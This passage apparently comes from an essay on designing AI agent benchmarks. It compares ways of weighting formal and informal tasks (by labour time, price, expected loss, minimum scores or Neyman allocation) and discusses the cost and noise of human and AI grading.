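Some designers use money or labour time to set weights, because an hour of one person's work can be worth more than an hour of another's. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval* at OpenAI, starting with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages, which gave them 44 occupations and 1,320 tasks. They priced each task by multiplying the hours it takes by the median hourly wage for the job.

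They used value to choose the occupations, but their headline result is a simple share of comparisons in which experts liked the model's work at least as much as a professional's. Zhou and colleagues went further in OmegaUse-OfficeVal by weighting each task's score. They used two weights, the time junior office workers took to do the task and the task's likely market price. The price came from workers' own experience for about 20% of the tasks and from experts' estimates for the rest.

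| Model | Unweighted | Weighted by labour time | Weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 17.91 | 30.13 | 93.51 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.51 | 34.73 | 106.50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.00 | 31.29 | 95.96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.48 | 27.14 | 79.33 |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.82 | 30.81 | 76.97 |

The columns use different scales, so only the order within each one is meaningful. GLM-5.2 leads on unweighted scores but comes fourth by labour time and third by price. MiniMax M3 rises from last on unweighted scores to third by labour time. The top three unweighted scores are within a point of one another on only 100 tasks, so chance could also have changed their order. The weights clearly affect the ranking, but the table isn't enough to show which model is best.

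Suppose a formal task would take a person 30 minutes and an informal one five. If 30% of use is formal, formal tasks make up 9 of every 12.5 minutes of labour, so informal tasks get 28% of the weight when tasks are weighted by labour time. Agent B then leads Agent A by only 0.6 points, even though it succeeds far more often at informal tasks, which make up most of what people ask for.

Weighting tasks by wages gives no weight to errands that nobody is paid to do. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 79 benchmarks, also warns against treating human working hours as economic value. An agent that saves an hour of typing but needs 50 minutes of checking saves only ten minutes.

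Choosing valuable occupations doesn't guarantee that a test includes informal tasks either. GDPval leaves out work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge or on communication between people, and its prompts contain the full context. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble inferring the missing context. The occupations and their economic value were the same in both versions, so a test suite can weight occupations correctly and still overstate how well a model will do when its instructions leave out context.

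Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object in principle to weighting by the whole economy. They argue that AI's impact is concentrated in a few fields and will become more so, and that many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their benchmark therefore covers 11 fields, including chip design and cybersecurity, and leaves out industries such as government and real estate.

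This is a good argument for a suite meant to track the most capable models where they will matter most, but a poor one for a suite that people use to choose an assistant for their own laptop. Stewart also reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the cost of any other transformative technology in history, so a task that isn't worth giving to today's best model may soon be worth giving to an equally good but cheaper one.

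### Weighting by expected loss

Labour time and price measure the value of a success, which can be very different from the harm a failure does, as with the pharmacist's prescription. An expected-loss scheme multiplies how often people use a setting by how much harm a failure there does.

Suppose a formal failure costs $1,000 and an informal one costs $5, and people use each agent 1,000 times, 700 of them informally. Agent A fails 15 of 300 formal tasks, which costs $15,000, and 280 of 700 informal ones, which costs $1,400, for a total of $16,400. Agent B fails 36 formal tasks and 140 informal ones, for a total of $36,700. On these numbers, choosing by the formal suite leads to the right agent, although A's users would see 295 failures and B's only 176.

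Musa also adjusted his test procedures for critical operations, and his reliability targets follow the same logic. Lecture slides from Rochester Institute of Technology reproduce his table of tolerable failure rates. The table allows about one failure in 1,000 hours if a failure costs $1,000, and one in ten hours if it costs $10. For a failure that kills one or two people, which the table counts as about $1 million, it allows one in a million hours. In each case, the expected loss is about a dollar an hour.

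Agent A is cheaper than agent B only if a formal failure costs more than about 6.7 times as much as an informal one. If a formal failure costs $1,000, B is cheaper when the average informal failure costs more than $150.

A few expensive accidents could raise the average that far. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's failures on GDPval rated about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. If 3% of informal failures cost $10,000 each and the rest still cost $5, the average would be about $305. A would then lose about $100,000 and B about $79,000.

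Those accidents are easy to miss in a test. If a suite has 100 informal tasks, A will fail about 40 of them, and there is a 30% chance that none of those failures will be expensive. Expected loss is the right basis for a company choosing an agent, but the weights it gives are only as accurate as the estimates of rare costs, which are the hardest to make.

### Minimum scores and separate scores

An average lets a good score in one setting offset a bad score in another, but good performance in one setting doesn't always help users in another. A robotaxi's excellent record on freeways doesn't help a passenger who needs to reach a shop door. A test suite can instead require a minimum score in every setting. If the minimum is 75%, B passes and A fails, whatever the weights.

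Some benchmarks already use a strict form of this rule. ToolSandbox, which Xu and colleagues describe, scores a task as zero if the agent takes any forbidden action, however much of the rest it gets right. This scoring suits actions such as publishing a secret key, because finishing the task doesn't make up for the harm.

Minimum scores are very sensitive to chance. Suppose an agent would succeed at 80% of tasks in each of five settings, and each setting has 20 test tasks and a minimum score of 75%. The agent should pass, but while it has about an 80% chance of passing in any one setting, it has only about a 34% chance of passing in all five. With 200 tasks in each setting, it would pass in all five more than 80% of the time.

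They can also let a handful of tasks decide a ranking. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in which agents make software run faster. The benchmark combines results with a harmonic mean, an average that low values pull down sharply. In the submissions studied, the ten worst tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the quantity that determines the score. Penalizing severe slowdowns is reasonable, but a difference in rank may then reflect a few very poor results rather than general ability. A pass mark for each setting, based on enough tasks, avoids that problem.

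Alternatively, a suite can publish a separate score for each setting without combining them. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's combined index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A software company that chose by combined score would have bought the model that scored lower on software engineering.

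A public test suite should probably publish formal and informal scores side by side, along with one combined score and the reason for its weights. If it doesn't publish a combined score, a journalist or an advertiser will produce a ranking anyway. Readers who see that system A scored 95 on formal tasks and 60 on informal ones, while system B scored 88 and 80, can apply their own weights. For a general-purpose assistant, estimated use is the most natural basis for the combined score, because the consequences of failure vary too much between users to base the weights on them.

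### How many informal tasks a suite needs

A setting's weight and its number of test tasks are separate decisions. A suite can give informal settings 70% of the score with only 20 informal tasks, but the score will be very uncertain.

*TS-Neyman* (2026) describes the standard rule for dividing a fixed number of tests, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman gave his name to. The number of tests in each group should be proportional to the size of the group multiplied by its standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary within it. In a suite, the weight takes the place of size:

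tasks in a setting ∝ weight × standard deviation

When an agent either passes or fails each task, the standard deviation of its results is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its success rate. This is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, so another test adds information if the agent passes half the time but none if it always passes.

Agent A's standard deviation is √(0.95 × 0.05) = 0.218 on formal tasks and √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.490 on informal ones. Multiplying these by their weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.065 and 0.343. The informal share is 0.343 / (0.065 + 0.343), or about 84%, so a suite of 200 tasks should have 168 informal ones.

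The table shows how the split affects A's combined score of 70.5. The standard error is the typical size of the error from testing on a limited number of tasks.

| Informal tasks out of 200 | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| 20 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 3.5 |
| 140 | 3.0 |
| 168 | 2.9 |

Increasing the informal tasks from 20 to 100 cuts the error by more than half. Going from 140, which matches their weight, to the ideal 168 hardly reduces it further. For B the ideal is about 74% informal, so no single split is best for every agent. Matching the number of tasks to the weights is a good rule for a suite that ranks many agents.

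The choice of method has also made a modest difference in research on language models. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compared several ways of choosing which questions to score on a benchmark of academic knowledge. Scoring the same number of questions from each group, or a number proportional to the group's size, reduced the squared error to about 91% of what random selection produced. A method close to Neyman's reduced it to about 84%.

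A tester also has to estimate the success rates before using the formula, and a small trial can give misleading estimates. If a tester first tries A on five formal tasks, there is a 77% chance that it passes all five. Its estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would assign no further formal tasks. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a small trial can make this method less efficient than an even split.

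Weighting tasks by precision, so that whatever the suite measures best counts most, would favour formal tasks for reasons unrelated to their importance, because they are cheaper to run and A's results on them vary less. Researchers often use precision weights to combine several studies of the same quantity, but *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents imitate the participants in psychology experiments, rejects them because its tasks measure different things. With precision weights, one large study could dominate the score and hide failures on smaller, equally important ones. Testers could also change the score just by running more simulations.

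A setting with little weight may still need many tasks. If a company gives informal tasks 1% of the weight because it expects their failures to do little harm, the formula assigns them only about 3% of the tests. With so few tests, the company would be unlikely to discover that some of those failures do serious harm. Finding rare accidents takes more tasks than estimating an average precisely. It may also require repeating tasks, since an agent can pass one day and fail the next.

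### The cost and noise of human grading

Most of these calculations assume that informal tasks cost the same to test as formal ones and that the scores are correct. Often neither is true. A program can score a formal task at almost no cost, but many informal tasks need a person to score them.

In GDPval, an expert needed 109 minutes on average to review a piece of work for the first time, at a cost of about $86. For the published results, three experts graded each of three attempts at each of 220 tasks, for a total of 1,980 reviews per model. If every review took as long as a first one, grading one model would cost about $170,000.

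The best division of tasks also depends on cost. For a fixed budget, the standard rule divides each group's share by the square root of its cost per task, then rescales the shares to total 100%. If a formal task costs $1 to test and an informal one costs $86, the ideal share of informal tasks for A falls from 84% to about 36%, though they would still take up about 98% of the budget. The shortage of informal tasks in current suites is therefore partly a sensible response to cost, but testers can run fewer informal tasks without reducing their weight in the score.

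Paying experts doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict. On GDPval, two experts agreed 71% of the time. If they were giving yes-or-no verdicts and each made mistakes independently at the same rate, they would agree that often if each was wrong about 17.6% of the time. With such graders, A's 60% success rate on informal tasks would be measured as 56%, and B's 80% as 69%.

Grading mistakes in both directions pull scores towards the middle, so the 20-point gap shrinks to 13. A tester would need nearly three times as many informal tasks to tell the two agents apart as reliably as before. Noisy grading also reduces the effective weight of informal settings, which would now need a weight of 35%, up from 26%, for B to overtake A.

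Not every disagreement is a mistake, since two people may want their folders arranged differently. In that case, the person who asked for the work should judge it rather than a panel of experts. Dana could check a tidied folder in about five minutes, which costs far less than $86. *Computer Agent Arena* collected judgments this way, and some agents ranked differently than they had on OSWorld.

Many benchmark designers prefer grading by software. Zhou and colleagues chose checking programs for OmegaUse-OfficeVal because human grading is slow, expensive, subjective and hard to repeat. They also rejected AI judges, because designers will want to replace the judge as models improve, and scores from different judges may not be comparable. The survey by Xu and colleagues lists expert assessment as the method for only two of its 79 benchmarks.

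One of the two is the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects such as ring designs and advertising videos. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes trying to replace its human graders with an AI judge. The researchers tuned the judge until it matched the human verdicts on four older agents, then applied it to two new models. Human graders accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects, and the judge accepted 17.9%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 8.33% and 18.8%.

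The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it may be good enough for comparing models on that benchmark. But a combined score depends on the size of the gaps between models as well as their order, and the judge shrank the gap between these two models from 2.1 points to 0.9. If a suite scored its formal tasks with exact programs and its informal ones with a judge like this, the formal tasks would again have more influence than their weight implies.

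The Center for AI Safety attributes the judge's errors to the difficulty of judging. For one architectural project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which current agents do poorly.

Breaking a judgement into parts may help. Xu and colleagues report that on the StartupBench benchmark, an AI judge that assessed each requirement separately agreed with experts more often than one that gave a single verdict. A tester could also correct the score for the judge's error rates, as Sumyk and Kosovan did with their AI grader. But testers would have to remeasure those rates for each new generation of models, since the Remote Labor Index judge was accurate until the models changed.

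### Whether cheap failures deserve much weight

Even if testers could grade informal tasks cheaply and accurately, someone could object that failures in these settings usually do little harm. Musa's table allows a much higher rate of minor failures than of dangerous ones. If a test suite gave a parking scrape the same weight as driving into a closed freeway lane, developers might spend their time preventing scrapes.

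The objection holds for direct losses. If each informal failure costs $5, an agent could improve its informal success rate by ten points and raise its loss-weighted score by only about 0.1. A company that cared only about those losses would be right to ignore the improvement.

But some informal settings have high stakes, such as a patient describing a headache or a road crew moving cones at night, and testers can't safely let agents fail in them hundreds of times. If failures there have the same causes as failures in parking lots and on laptops, then an agent that fails low-stakes informal tests is also likely to fail in these settings, and the tests deserve more weight than the harm from low-stakes failures alone would justify.

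Suppose 2% of the 1,000 uses are informal ones in which a failure costs $10,000. If each agent fails as often in these 20 uses as in informal ones where failures cost little, A will fail eight times and B four. A's total loss rises to about $96,000 and B's to about $77,000, so B is now the better choice. If the share were 1%, the two agents would lose almost the same amount.

The computer agents on OSWorld 2.0 and the medical chatbots both asked too few questions, which is some evidence of a common cause. An agent that doesn't ask Dana which hotel bill is right may have the same weakness as a chatbot that doesn't ask how a headache started, even though the agent's mistake costs $26 and the chatbot's could kill the patient.

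Nobody appears to have measured whether agents that do better at informal, low-stakes tasks also do better at dangerous ones. Many failures come from a weakness in a particular skill, so a self-driving car's trouble detecting thin chains doesn't help predict how a chatbot will question a patient. A failure in an informal setting should be most useful as a warning when the same software also works in dangerous settings.

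Waymo's history may be an example. In both the gate collisions and the later freeway incidents, someone had closed a normally open route, and the software failed to detect the closure or respond to it properly. The gate collisions were low-stakes evidence of a difficulty that later became dangerous. The similarity is easier to see in hindsight, though, and the software update that made gate collisions much rarer did not keep the cars out of closed freeway lanes.
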